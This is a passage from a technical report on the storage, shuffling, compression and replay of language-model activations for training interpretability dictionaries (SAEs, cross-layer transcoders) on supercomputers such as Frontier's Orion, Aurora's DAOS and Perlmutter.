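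The harvesting program can then collect a bucket of activation vectors in memory, shuffle them and append them to a shard. Training can read that shard from beginning to end at full speed. A bucket of a million vectors from one layer fits easily in a node's memory.

This stops working if the harvest records every layer. A 200 GB bucket in a node's memory holds about 230,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3's residual stream or 48,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B's, and the latter is only about 48 documents of 1,000 tokens. A harvest for a cross-layer transcoder also has to use the same random order in every layer, so that training doesn't have to search for the matching vectors. Each vector needs a document and position label regardless, because shuffling destroys the original order.

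For all-layer caches, it is better to mix the vectors as they are read. A training program can read contiguous 16 MiB blocks from random places in many shards into a large memory buffer and draw its batches from there. Each block holds 512 vectors from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, so a 64 GiB buffer holds about two million vectors from 4,096 different places in the cache. This mixes the vectors better than a bucket of a million consecutive ones does. The disk heads still have to move between blocks, but only once for every 512 vectors instead of once for each vector.

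With blocks of this size, the total read rate should be close to the sequential rate, although the project should measure it with a few test shards. Larger blocks would read faster but mix the data less thoroughly.

### A full shuffle of 100 TB

Anthropic shuffled its activations completely, as it described in a 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of that post by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, puts the dataset at 100 TB. The summary is second-hand and advertises the firm's services, so its details deserve some caution, but the method it describes is standard.

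In the first version, every job read the entire dataset and kept only the vectors that belonged in its one chunk of shuffled output. This is simple, but total reading grows with the square of the dataset's size, because doubling the dataset doubles both the number of chunks and the reading needed for each. According to the summary, this became a bottleneck that lasted several days.

Anthropic replaced it with a shuffle in several passes. A version with two passes works like this:

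1. Each job reads a different part of the dataset once and sends every vector to a randomly chosen bin, writing a separate file for each bin.
2. Each job in the second pass collects all the files for one bin, shuffles their contents in memory and writes the result.

For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the 262 TB cache needs about 1,300 chunks if a node can shuffle 200 GB in memory. The first method would read 344 PB, which would take more than 17 hours at Orion's peak read speed and over two months at 1% of it. The two-pass method would read 524 TB and write the same amount, which would take between five and six hours at 1% of the peak speeds.

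On Orion, the project should shuffle one layer at a time and delete the intermediate files as it goes. If 1,300 jobs each write 1,300 files for each layer, they create 1.7 million intermediate files of about 150 MB. The first 8 MiB of each file goes to flash, for a total of 14 TB, which is acceptable. Shuffling all 126 layers at once would create over 200 million files and put 1.8 PB on the flash tier. Even with one layer at a time, the layer temporarily needs twice the space because the original and shuffled copies both exist.

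A full shuffle requires about two extra reads and two extra writes of the entire dataset. That is a small addition for a cache that will serve dozens of training runs, but it is hard to justify for one or two, because there is little evidence that a full shuffle produces better dictionaries than bucket shuffling.

### Letting several runs share one read

Since the runs in a sweep can train on the same activations, Lieberum and colleagues put data servers between the disks and the training jobs. Several servers handle each site, reading separate contiguous slices of the dataset in parallel. Each server keeps batches in memory, sends them to any training job on request, and replaces the oldest with new data from disk.

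Some jobs fall behind others because a wide dictionary takes longer per batch, and jobs sometimes crash or have to give up their machines to other work. Each job therefore keeps a list of the batches it has processed. If the batches it missed are no longer in the server's memory, the server can go through the dataset again to supply them.

The drawback is that different runs don't necessarily see the same batches, or see them in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth it. They are surely right for a suite of dictionaries, but these differences would spoil a controlled comparison like Yeung's, which depended on an identical data order.

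On Frontier, the 630 runs for five sparsity levels on each layer of Llama 3.1 405B would read a total of 143 GB/s from Orion instead of 713 GB/s. The servers mainly need memory and network bandwidth, so they could run on the CPUs of the training nodes.

A project training smaller dictionaries may not need servers. A dictionary of 131,072 entries for a 7,168-wide model takes about 30 GB during training, so each of a node's eight devices can train its own copy with a different sparsity level. If the eight runs advance in step and receive the same batches in the same order, the node reads only 141 MB/s, an eighth of what it would need if the devices worked on separate parts of the data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same dictionary takes 69 GB, slightly more than a device's 64 GB, so each run would need two devices or an optimizer that uses less memory.

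### Llama Scope's way around slow disks

He and colleagues didn't have enough disk space or disk speed for a conventional cache, so they ran the language model and the SAE on the same GPUs instead of storing activations on disk. The model fills a buffer in memory with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. When the SAE has used half the buffer, training pauses while the model refills it, and the program shuffles the whole buffer again.

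Refilling the buffer when it is half empty, rather than completely empty, improves the mixing by combining activations from different rounds. Each activation has about an even chance of surviving each refill, so some remain for several rounds and end up in batches with activations from tokens that the model processed much later.

Generating activations is slow but takes relatively little GPU memory, while training a wide SAE is fast but takes a lot. He et al. therefore put a full copy of the language model on every GPU and split the SAE across all of them. Each GPU fills its own buffer with activations, and the program combines small batches from all the buffers into one input for the SAE.

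With this design, they could train dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. They estimate that saving the activations in advance would have taken about 2 TB of storage and a disk speed of at least 500 MB/s. That speed fits the formula, since for their smaller dictionaries, with 32,768 entries and two bytes per value, 500 MB/s corresponds to 98 trillion operations per second, about a third of the A100's rated speed. The 2 TB looks low for a full training run because it holds only about 240 million activations of 8,192 bytes each. A run over billions of tokens would need several times as much space or have to reuse activations.

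With their method, the model must generate the same activations again for every new dictionary size at the same site. They trained only two sizes per site, so they estimate the redundant work at one to two times the amount needed with a cache. It would be far more with a dozen runs per site.

The layout doesn't work unchanged for the largest models, because a copy of Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on one GPU or even one Frontier node. A project would have to run the model on one group of nodes and train on another. The shuffled, half-refilled buffer would still work there, and it is just as useful for a program that reads from disk.

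### Prefetching and staging

Prefetching means reading the next batches while the GPUs are still working on the current ones. Any serious data loader does it, because it hides short delays, though it doesn't make the disks faster. With 200 GB of memory set aside for prefetched batches, a node can keep training through a file system pause of 22 seconds for a dictionary of 16,384 entries, about three minutes for 131,072 entries, and nearly 24 minutes for a million.

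Staging goes further by copying part of the cache to the solid-state drives inside the nodes before training starts. OLCF lists combined peak speeds for Frontier's node drives of over 75 TB/s for reading and 35 TB/s for writing, and more than 15 billion random reads per second. Dividing these by the number of nodes gives the figures for one node:

| Per Frontier node | Value |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 3.84 TB |
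| Peak read speed | 7.6 GB/s |
| Peak write speed | 3.6 GB/s |
| Random reads per second | 1.5 million |
| Time to fill the drives | 18 minutes |
| Time to read them once | 8 minutes |

The random-read rate matters most for shuffling. If the drive works in 4 KiB units, fetching 79,000 vectors of width 7,168 each second takes about 316,000 small reads per second, or about a fifth of what a node's drives can do. A training program could pick single vectors at random from its local data without using buckets or buffers. Dense training with 16,384 entries would still need data faster than the drives can supply it, since it requires 9.1 GB/s when all eight devices work on separate data.

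Staging helps only if the job reads the data more than once. Copying the cache to the drives takes one full read from Orion, so a job that makes a single pass might as well train directly from Orion. The copy also has to be repeated each time a job starts.

Activations from one layer of DeepSeek-V3 at 8 billion tokens fit on the drives of 30 nodes, and those from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B fit on the drives of 69. The 69 nodes would need to read about 250 GB/s from Orion to fill their drives at full speed, which matches the direct bandwidth between Orion and one group of 128 compute nodes. Staging the whole 33 PB cache would take about 8,600 nodes, or 87% of the machine, so it isn't feasible for ordinary use.

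How the slices are divided among nodes also affects what the job can train. If 30 nodes train one dictionary together, each can read its own slice, and every combined batch includes activations from all 30 slices. But if each node trains a different dictionary, that dictionary gets only a thirtieth of the data unless the nodes exchange activations over the network, as Gemma Scope's servers did.

Staging helps most when one node reads a small set of activations many times. Koriagin and colleagues found in tests on Llama-3.1 8B that 160 million activations were enough for a dictionary of about 128,000 entries. At a width of 7,168 and two bytes per value, a set of that size would take up 2.3 TB and fit on a single node's drives. Eight passes over it would take about four and a half hours at the benchmark speed, and the node would read from Orion only once, for about eleven minutes.

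## Storage at Argonne, at Berkeley and on Frontier's successor

Two other Department of Energy centres, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and NERSC in Berkeley, run large machines for open research. Either could probably find room for a cache of one Llama 3.1 405B layer (262 TB) if a project asked. The 33 PB cache of every layer is much harder to place because it would take up a third of the main disk system on Argonne's Aurora and three quarters of the scratch system on NERSC's Perlmutter.

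### Aurora's disk system

Aurora has 10,624 nodes and can store large project data on Flare, a Lustre file system on hard disks, or on a flash store that runs different software. Kulyavtsev and McPheeters (2025), in *ALCF Site Update*, list Flare at 100 PB and 650 GB/s, about 15% of the capacity of Orion's disks and 12% of their read speed. Without shared data servers, training five sparsity levels for every layer of Llama 3.1 405B at once would need 713 GB/s, more than Flare can deliver. Argonne's Eagle file system has the same hardware as Flare but serves the laboratory's smaller machines.

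The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, gives each project 1 TB and a million files on Flare by default. ALCF's *Data Policy* says both limits are negotiable. Unlike Oak Ridge's 50 TB limit, the system enforces them, and a job that reaches the hard limit fails when it tries to write. A project that needs a larger quota therefore has to get it before it starts saving activations. ALCF also cuts the quota of any project that has filled less than half of its space after six months, so a project that spends those months preparing its text could lose the space it had reserved for activations.

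ALCF doesn't purge Flare while a project is running, so a cache can sit unread between two rounds of training. When the project ends, its quota drops to zero, and members lose access to the directory after 180 days. Flare isn't backed up, so members have to copy anything they want to keep to ALCF's tape archive, which retains it for two years, or to another site.

ALCF estimates the archive's effective capacity at about 186 PB, assuming that the tape drives compress data by a factor of 1.25 to 2. Shards that the harvesting program has already compressed will hardly shrink further, so the archive can hold only about 93 to 149 PB of them.

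A 33 PB request would be unusually large at Argonne. All projects on Grand, Flare's predecessor, together had about 16 PB of data when ALCF staff emptied it in 2023. Argonne may eventually add more disk. Data Center Dynamics' *DOE's Argonne Lab considers spending $20m on 400PB of supercomputer storage* describes a request to suppliers for information about a new 400 PB system costing $15–20 million. At that price, 33 PB would cost $1.2–1.7 million, but the system was only under consideration.

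### Aurora's flash store

The flash store runs open-source software called DAOS (Distributed Asynchronous Object Storage). Its 1,024 servers each have 16 solid-state drives of 15.3 TB and 16 modules of persistent memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. ALCF's *DAOS Architecture* lists the whole system's capacity as 230 PB and its bandwidth as more than 30 TB/s.

Users have had much less than that. In April 2025, according to Kulyavtsev and McPheeters, the production cluster had 128 servers, a second cluster of 128 was for testing applications, and the manufacturer was still testing about 700 more. The production cluster was planned to have about 800. In November 2025, an example in training slides from ALCF (2025) still showed 127 servers. A notice on ALCF's *Support Center* that December announced an upgraded cluster, which may be larger. ALCF advises users to ask its support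 staff or run a benchmark to find out how many servers are running.

The 128 servers have 31 PB of raw storage, or about 26 PB with the redundancy that ALCF recommends. The 33 PB cache would need about 160 servers, so it wouldn't fit even if one project had the entire cluster.

DAOS has no default quota. Project members email ALCF to request a pool, which is space physically reserved for their project, typically 100 TB or more. The pool also has to hold the redundant data, so a 262 TB cache needs about 311 TB. ALCF's example pool had 485 TB of flash, with 119 GB on each of 4,064 storage targets. ALCF (2023) says performance grows with the number of targets, so even a small pool can use the whole cluster's speed. However, each slice is under 2% of its target, so other pools must be using the same drives and competing for their bandwidth.

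Intel tested 793 servers with 8,192 compute nodes and measured about 24 TB/s for both reading and writing, or 31 GB/s per server. At that rate 128 servers should deliver 3.9 TB/s, and Argonne (2025) puts the production cluster's peak at around 4 TB/s. ALCF's table of expected speeds is less reliable, because it lists a theoretical peak of 20 TB/s for 800 servers, which is less than Intel measured with 793.

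### What DAOS changes for reading shards

DAOS stores files and directories as objects spread over all the servers. The node running a program calculates where each piece is, so DAOS has no central metadata server that the program must query for a file's location, as Lustre does. Each target on a server has its own storage, threads and network connection, so a node can contact it without involving the server's other targets (ALCF, 2024).

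This mostly helps people with millions of small files. LRZ's *DAOS File System*, a guide from a German supercomputing centre, notes that on a conventional file system one user creating millions of files slows everyone down. With 16 GiB shards, a training job makes so few metadata requests that it would benefit little.

Flash storage and the way DAOS divides files matter more for activations. With ALCF's recommended settings, DAOS cuts a file into 2 MiB chunks and spreads each chunk over 16 servers in 128 KiB cells, plus three parity cells. One cell holds exactly four residual-stream vectors from Llama 3.1 405B. Reading a random vector should therefore involve only one solid-state drive, whereas Orion would probably have to move the heads of eleven hard disks. For jobs that write more than one file per node, as most harvests do, ALCF recommends spreading each file over 32 servers instead of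 all of them.

*Distributed Asynchronous Object Storage (DAOS) on Aurora* (Lombardi and Velusamy, 2025) gives a design figure on the order of a million operations per second per server. Intel's results suggest a lower rate in practice. In the harder version of its test, processes read interleaved pieces of about 47 KB from one shared file, and the 793 servers delivered 9.4 TB/s, or about 250,000 pieces per second per server. At that rate, 128 servers would deliver about 32 million pieces per second.

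The test didn't read in random order, but order matters much less on flash than on disk. At 32 million vectors per second, the 128 servers could supply about 400 nodes, each training a dictionary of 131,072 entries at a Frontier node's benchmark speed. A similar estimate for Orion's disks gives five nodes. A project using DAOS could probably skip the full shuffle and draw vectors at random, though it should try this on a few shards first. ALCF documents a PyTorch data loader that reads from DAOS without going through the slower file-system interface.

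Aurora's 2023 result still led IO500's *Production ISC26 List* (2026), a ranking of storage systems. Its bandwidth score, which combines large and small requests, was 10,066 GiB/s. The best Lustre system in the top five scored 709 GiB/s, though it may have been a much smaller installation.

### How safe data on DAOS is

Each project chooses a level of protection when it creates a container, the unit inside a pool that holds its files, and usually can't change it later. This level, called the redundancy factor, is the number of servers that can fail at the same time without data loss. Each server has two storage engines, and ALCF (2025) warns that with a factor of zero, a single engine failure loses or corrupts data.

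ALCF's guide recommends a redundancy factor of three. If up to three servers fail, DAOS rebuilds their contents on the remaining ones while jobs continue. But the guide's sample job script uses a factor of one, so a project that copies it gets much weaker protection. Checksums, which detect corrupted data, are off by default.

The bigger risk is administrative, because ALCF describes the DAOS system as an initial test configuration and says it will eventually wipe the data, after warning users, to set up a larger one. The original plan in ALCF (2024) was to keep data for the life of a project, six months to three years, and to use Lustre for backup and cold storage. For now, a cache on DAOS is best treated as a working copy, with a second copy on Flare or a tested way to regenerate it. Argonne has set aside eight nodes for copying between the two systems. Because of Flare's speed, copying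 262 TB takes at least seven minutes and copying 33 PB takes at least 14 hours.

### Perlmutter's scratch and tape archive

Perlmutter's scratch system also runs Lustre, but entirely on flash. NERSC's *Perlmutter Scratch* lists a capacity of 44 PB, a bandwidth of more than 6 TB/s, and 4 million random 4 KiB operations per second. The system is slightly faster than Orion's disks but has a fifteenth of their capacity.

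Random reads are still much slower here than large ones. Even if each of the 4 million operations per second fetched a whole vector of 14,336 bytes, the system would deliver 57 GB/s, about 1% of peak. If a vector took four operations, the system could supply only about 13 training nodes. Reading large blocks from many shards and mixing them in memory is therefore still worthwhile.

NERSC's *File System Quotas* lists a limit of 20 TB and 10 million files per user on scratch. A user can exceed the space limit by up to 10 TB for 24 hours, but the smallest of the three caches, at 33 TB, is still too large for one person. NERSC counts files toward their owner's quota wherever they are stored, so two colleagues could each own half of the 33 TB cache. A 262 TB cache would need 14 owners, so it makes more sense to request a larger quota using NERSC's form.

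NERSC can delete scratch files after eight weeks without access. A cache last read on day 40 would be at risk from about day 96, compared with day 131 at Oak Ridge. It might last longer, because NERSC only starts purging when the system passes a certain level of fullness, and it may set a cutoff longer than eight weeks to remove the oldest files first. NERSC also gives users a list of files due for deletion, which Oak Ridge considers infeasible, and a record of files already deleted. It can delete a user's scratch files one week after closing the account.

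For longer storage, each project gets 20 TB on the slower Community file system, which is not purged. Department of Energy programme managers decide on larger quotas, normally as part of a yearly application. The tape archive's default allocation is 1 TB, but NERSC's sample output for checking quotas shows limits of 133 TiB and 1.44 PiB, so much larger allocations seem possible. The archive keeps a single copy on tape, in the same facility. NERSC says it has never deleted archived files for lack of space, but its *File Systems overview* tells users to keep another copy at a different institution.

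### The same three caches on each system

Each cell in the last three columns gives the cache's size relative to the default quota, its share of total capacity, and the time needed to read it once in full at peak speed. The DAOS capacities are estimates that allow for the recommended redundancy. For the speed of 800 servers, the table uses Intel's measurement with 793.

| System | Default quota | Capacity | Peak read speed | 33 TB | 262 TB | 33 PB |
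|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, disk tier | 50 TB per work area | 668 PB | 5.5 TB/s | 0.7×; 0.005%; 6 s | 5.2×; 0.04%; 48 s | 660×; 5%; 1.7 hours |
| Flare (Aurora) | 1 TB per project | 100 PB | 0.65 TB/s | 33×; 0.03%; 51 s | 262×; 0.3%; 7 min | 33,000×; 33%; 14 hours |
| DAOS (Aurora), 128 servers | None; pool on request | 26 PB | 4 TB/s | 0.1%; 8 s | 1%; 66 s | Does not fit |
| DAOS (Aurora), 800 servers, planned | None; pool on request | 165 PB | 24 TB/s | 0.02%; 1.4 s | 0.2%; 11 s | 20%; 23 min |
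| Perlmutter scratch | 20 TB per user | 44 PB | 6 TB/s | 1.7×; 0.08%; 6 s | 13×; 0.6%; 44 s | 1,650×; 75%; 1.5 hours |

The default quotas differ by a factor of 50, but this mostly affects how early a project has to ask the help desk for more space. DAOS looks like the best of these systems for a single layer that many runs will read in random order, provided the project can replace the data after a wipe. Only Orion clearly has room for all 126 layers today.

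### Storage for Discovery

Frontier's successor, Discovery, is still only planned. Oak Ridge invited bids in July 2024, and OLCF's technical requirements describe two kinds of storage. One is a parallel file system for the whole centre, large enough to hold 60 days of output. The other, which OLCF may not buy, is a smaller store for AI work, designed for random reads. Users would copy their data into it at the start of a job.

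The AI store's minimum capacity is one forty-fifth of the file system's. If the file system were the size of Orion's disk tier, that minimum would be about 15 PB, enough for dozens of single-layer caches but not for the 33 PB one. The AI store's intended use closely resembles dictionary learning. Bidders had to estimate the speed of random 32 KiB reads from shared datasets of tens to hundreds of tebibytes, and each read is exactly the size of one residual-stream vector from Llama 3.1 405B.

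The purge may also delete expired files sooner. The file system must be able to scan all its files and delete 100 million of them within 24 hours, so a slow purge would be less likely to leave an expired cache in place.

On 27 October 2025, HPE (2025) announced that Discovery would have an all-flash DAOS system, the K3000, and a Lustre system, the E2000. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025) confirmed the K3000 the same day. HPE promises four times as many operations per second per storage rack as on Frontier, but neither announcement gives capacity or bandwidth.

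Lockwood's *Cray K3000* lists up to 12.32 PB of drives per rack and 85 GB/s per server. With the redundancy ALCF recommends, a 33 PB cache would need four full racks. OLCF's *Discovery, the game-changing successor to Frontier, is coming!* gives 2028 as the arrival date, and heise online's *Supercomputers* reports, citing AMD, that Discovery will go into operation in 2029.

OLCF hasn't announced whether Orion will outlast Frontier. It probably won't outlast it by much, since the new file system is meant to serve the centre's other machines as well. Data Center Dynamics' *ORNL shreds 32,000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer* reports that Oak Ridge staff shredded the drives of Alpine, the retired file system of Frontier's predecessor, in 2024 to prepare for Discovery. They had done the same with an older file system, Atlas, in 2019. A project that expects to need its activations after 2028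 should plan to move them or to run the model again.

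## Compressing activations and reusing a smaller set

A project that can't get the 33 PB needed to store activations from all layers of Llama 3.1 405B can record fewer layers, use fewer bytes per value or store fewer tokens. Storing four-bit values and one-eighth as many tokens would shrink the cache to about 1 PB. Experiments on small models support both reductions, but the published tests of their effect on dictionaries only cover models with up to 8 billion parameters.

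### Recording fewer layers

The simplest way to save space is to record fewer sites. Each layer's residual stream takes 262 TB at 8 billion tokens, so recording every fourth layer takes 8.4 PB instead of 33 PB. Leaving out layers doesn't affect the dictionaries trained on the recorded ones, whereas lossy compression can degrade them. A single layer is enough for some purposes. For example, Goodfire trained an SAE on its one-layer cache of Kimi K2 Thinking and used the dictionary entries to steer the model's written reasoning.

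The project can't do any analysis that follows information from layer to layer, such as training a cross-layer transcoder or finding where in the model a concept first appears. It also can't tell whether another layer would have represented the concept more clearly. Storing every second layer probably loses much less than half of the useful information, because a single layer usually changes the residual stream only slightly.

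### From four bytes to one

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that sets its exact value. A four-byte float has 8 bits of exponent and 23 of fraction. The two common two-byte formats are float16 and bfloat16. Float16 has 5 bits of exponent and 10 of fraction, so its rounding error is normally at most 0.05%, but it can't hold any number above 65,504. Bfloat16 has 8 bits of exponent and 7 of fraction, which gives it the range of a four-byte float but a rounding error of up to 0.4%.

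Going down to one byte usually means storing integers. The program divides the largest absolute value in a vector by 127 and uses the result as a scale factor. It then divides every value by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer. To recover the vector, it multiplies the integers by the scale. In this four-value example, the largest value is 2.54 and the scale is 0.02:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
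|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.837 | −1.274 | 0.052 | 2.540 |
| Divided by 0.02 | 41.85 | −63.70 | 2.60 | 127.00 |
| Stored integer | 42 | −64 | 3 | 127 |
| Recovered value | 0.84 | −1.28 | 0.06 | 2.54 |

No value is off by more than 0.01, which is half the scale. Small values have the largest relative errors, and the third is 15% too high. An activation from Llama 3.1 405B takes 16,388 bytes in this format, including four bytes for the scale, compared with 32,768 bytes at two bytes per value. Four-bit integers halve the size again but allow only 15 levels, from −7 to 7.

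### Why a few large values spoil the rounding

If the fourth value were 254 instead of 2.54, the scale would be 2. The stored integers would be 0, −1, 0 and 127. The recovered vector would be 0, −2, 0 and 254, which is exact for the large value but too inaccurate for the other three to be of much use.

Real activations often include values far larger than the typical one. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 models of up to about 35 billion parameters, and in 22 of them the largest value was in the residual stream. In the chat-tuned Gemma 3 27B, it reached 696,320, in a vector whose median absolute value was about 31. If that vector were stored in 8 bits with a single scale, every value with a magnitude below about 2,700 would round to zero. Activations in three Gemma models exceeded the float16 limit, so bfloat16 is the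 safer two-byte format unless a project has checked its model's largest values.

Chen and colleagues also tried 8-bit storage on eight models, using one scale for all tokens. For most of the models with medium or high peaks, the signal-to-noise ratio was 10 to 14 decibels, so the error was about 20% to 32% as large as the activations. Cutting off the most extreme values made the result much worse, because those values account for most of the signal's energy. For the same reason, the 20% to 32% average understates the relative error in the ordinary values.

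There are several better remedies:

- Giving each token its own scale stops one extreme token from spoiling the others.
- Standardising each channel helps with channels that are large on every token. A channel is one of the d positions in the vector. The program subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation before rounding.
- Storing the few largest channels in two bytes takes them out of the problem altogether.
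- Rotating the vector mixes all its channels. The program multiplies it by a fixed random matrix that preserves lengths, and reverses the rotation on reading. In a vector 16,384 values wide, a single value of 254 turns into contributions of about 2 to every channel.

Lossless compression can follow any of these steps. Programs such as zstd and LZ4 give common byte patterns shorter codes, so they work best when some values occur much more often than others. On GPT-2 activations, Yeung found that zstd shrank float16 values by only 8%, standardised 4-bit values by 22%, and 4-bit values produced by plain rounding by 62%. The 62% reduction is a bad sign, because plain rounding had turned many different values into the same few integers.

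### What CLT-Forge saves

*CLT-Forge*, a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, stores activations as 8-bit integers with one scale per layer in each chunk of data. Adding zstd compression reduces total storage by a factor of up to 3.6. Converting two-byte values to 8-bit integers halves their size, so zstd must contribute the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The reconstruction error is 12.5%, which is high for 8-bit values. Yeung's standardised 4-bit values had an error of about 10%. The models differ, and the two papers may define the error differently, but sharing one scale among many tokens would explain a poor result. Anyone using the library on a large model should probably add standardisation before relying on the 3.6 figure.

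The paper's main example is a cache of activations for 300 million tokens from Llama-3.2-1B, which shrank fivefold from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, whereas a factor of 3.6 would have left 5.6 TB. The 20 TB figure is also odd, because MLP inputs and outputs from 16 layers should take 39 TB at two bytes per value. I would therefore plan for a compression factor of at most 3.6.

In *CLT-Forge*'s speed tests, reading a saved cache was faster than running the model again. Zstd made the smallest files and read quickly, but it took longer to write them, while LZ4 was faster and compressed less. Yeung's measurements on an Nvidia A100 suggest that smaller files speed up training only slightly. The best run with 4-bit values was only 9% faster than the best run with four-byte floats, and unpacking the 4-bit values on the CPU made training slower than using uncompressed data. It is therefore better to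 unpack on the GPU, and the main benefit is likely to be saved space.

### How compression changes a dictionary

Yeung compared pairs of dictionaries that differed only in storage format, from layer 6 of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. An entry counts as retained if its responses to held-out tokens correlate above 0.9 with those of an entry in the other dictionary. The count excludes entries that respond to fewer than 0.1% of tokens.

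This count needs controls because SAE training is very sensitive to small changes. On GPT-2, changing one stored value in a million by the smallest step a four-byte float allows left only 70.5% of entries in place. Timing seems to matter more than size. A tiny change to the first training batch alone had nearly the same effect as changing every batch, while the same change halfway through training had almost none. A format that retains 60% of entries therefore hasn't necessarily destroyed 40% of the information. Yeung compares each format with the share retained after retraining on uncompressed data with a different random seed, a source of variation researchers already accept whenever they train an SAE.

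| Storage format | Bytes per token (GPT-2) | GPT-2, layer 6 | Pythia, layer 8 | Pythia, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float16 | 1,536 | 60.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit, standardised and rotated | 772 | 53.8% | 43.0% | 38.4% |
| 8-bit, plain | 772 | 46.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% |
| 4-bit, standardised and rotated | 388 | 37.7% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| 4-bit, plain | 388 | 15.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Uncompressed, new random seed | – | 23.0% | 15.7% | 18.4% |

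Pythia scores 100% with float16 because Yeung ran that model in bfloat16 and the conversion lost nothing.

Plain 4-bit rounding is clearly harmful because it changes the dictionary more than a new seed does, and it does worse on the larger model and at the deeper layer. Standardising the channels fixes most of this without using more space. Rotation had no detectable further benefit on GPT-2 once the channels were standardised, so a project can probably skip it. Reducing each GPT-2 vector from 768 values to 256, by principal component analysis or random projection, was worse than plain 4-bit rounding even though it took more space.

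The dictionaries from standardised 4-bit data also reconstructed activations almost as well as those from float16, leaving 13.6% of the variance unexplained in both cases. Yeung also looked at 774 entries that reappeared in every uncompressed run. Float16 kept 95.7% of them and standardised, rotated 4-bit storage kept 88.8%, compared with 58.9% for plain 4-bit. With ten times as much training, the 4-bit figure rose to 94.2%.

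Using bfloat16 arithmetic in the model introduces about as much error as storing activations in 8 bits. Running GPT-2 in bfloat16 instead of four-byte floats left 51.2% of entries in place, slightly fewer than storing standardised and rotated activations in 8 bits did. Developers normally run the largest models in bfloat16 or a coarser format, so 8-bit storage shouldn't be the main source of error for those models.

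I would be more careful with 4-bit storage. Yeung's longest runs processed 328 million activations, about 4% of the 8 billion in a large project. At that length, 4-bit storage retained 46.3% of entries, while different seeds agreed on 42.3%, so its lead over a new seed had narrowed to 4 percentage points. For SAEs with a learned threshold for each entry, the kind in Gemma Scope, Yeung could not rank the formats because even float16 was too close to the seed result.

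Average scores can also hide damage to unusual tokens. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* reduced the precision of the optimizer's running averages rather than of stored activations. Keeping those averages in eight bits made no detectable difference across 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, but the SAE's reconstruction error was 23 times higher on the unusually large activations at the start of a text. A test of a compressed cache should include such tokens, or whichever rare tokens matter to the project.

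### Replaying a smaller set

Training on the same activations several times also allows a smaller cache. Koriagin and colleagues tested how many distinct activations a dictionary needs for a fixed length of training. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, covering four dictionary sizes, three training lengths and eight sizes of stored set. Depending on the size of the set, training passed over it between once and 128 times.

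Quality rose quickly as small sets grew, then levelled off. For the longest runs, of 1.28 billion activations, the table shows the smallest stored set whose explained variance was within half a percentage point of the best result.

| Dictionary size | Best explained variance | Distinct activations needed | Passes | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% | 20 million | 64 | 164 GB |
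| 32,000 | 68.1% | 40 million | 32 | 328 GB |
| 64,000 | 70.3% | 80 million | 16 | 655 GB |
| 128,000 | 72.0% | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

The number of distinct activations required doubles when the dictionary size doubles, at roughly 1,200 per entry. Once a run is long enough, training longer barely changes this number, so longer runs save more. Every combination allowed at least an eightfold reduction.

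The eightfold saving depends on how much loss is acceptable. If the limit is a quarter of a percentage point, the largest dictionary needs twice as many distinct activations at the middle training length, so the saving drops to fourfold. Koriagin and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these small differences could be noise.

They describe the diminishing value of repetition with a formula. If a set of U activations is repeated R times after the first pass, it is worth as much as this number of new ones:

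$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

R* determines how quickly repeated activations lose value. In their fit, R* is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest. For the largest dictionary, eight passes over 160 million activations are worth about 910 million new ones, and further repetition would never bring the total above 1.45 billion.

### What replay can miss

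Repeating a stored set can't teach the SAE a concept that the set doesn't contain. If a concept appears independently in a share p of tokens, the probability that a set of U activations contains no examples of it is (1 − p)<sup>U</sup>. For a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens, a set of 160 million activations has a 20% chance of containing none. On average it contains 1.6 examples, so eight passes over the set typically repeat the same one or two. A set of 1.28 billion activations would contain about 13 different examples.

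Such a loss barely changes explained variance, because rare concepts account for little of the total variance. Automated interpretability scores for the entries came close to their best values only with two to four times as many distinct activations, though the differences were small. For a project looking for rare concepts, such as signs of deception, I would therefore treat eightfold replay as unproven even on small models.

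Which activations are stored matters as well as how many. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so keeping a random one in eight from 8 billion tokens gives more variety than keeping every token from the first billion. The model still has to process all 8 billion tokens, so this saves storage but no computing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a similar design, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of each fresh batch of activations. It also warns that dictionaries can behave alike without containing the same entries.

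A stored set also fixes the kind of text, so a project that later needs a different kind will have to run the model again. At the middle training length, a dictionary with 32,000 entries needed 80 million distinct activations from mathematical text, but 40 million from either Python code or ordinary web text. Koriagin and colleagues tested each dictionary on the same kind of text it was trained on, so their results don't show how well a dictionary trained on a small set of web text would work on code.

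### Combining the savings

The storage factors multiply because one reduces the bytes per value and the other reduces the number of values. The table applies them to Llama 3.1 405B.

| Method | Reduction | One layer | All 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-byte values, 8 billion tokens | – | 262 TB | 33 PB |
| 8-bit values | 2× | 131 TB | 16.5 PB |
| 8-bit values with zstd, *CLT-Forge*'s best case | 3.6× | 73 TB | 9.2 PB |
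| 4-bit values | 4× | 66 TB | 8.3 PB |
| Replay of 1 billion tokens | 8× | 33 TB | 4.1 PB |
| 8-bit values and replay | 16× | 16 TB | 2.1 PB |
| 4-bit values and replay | 32× | 8.2 TB | 1.0 PB |

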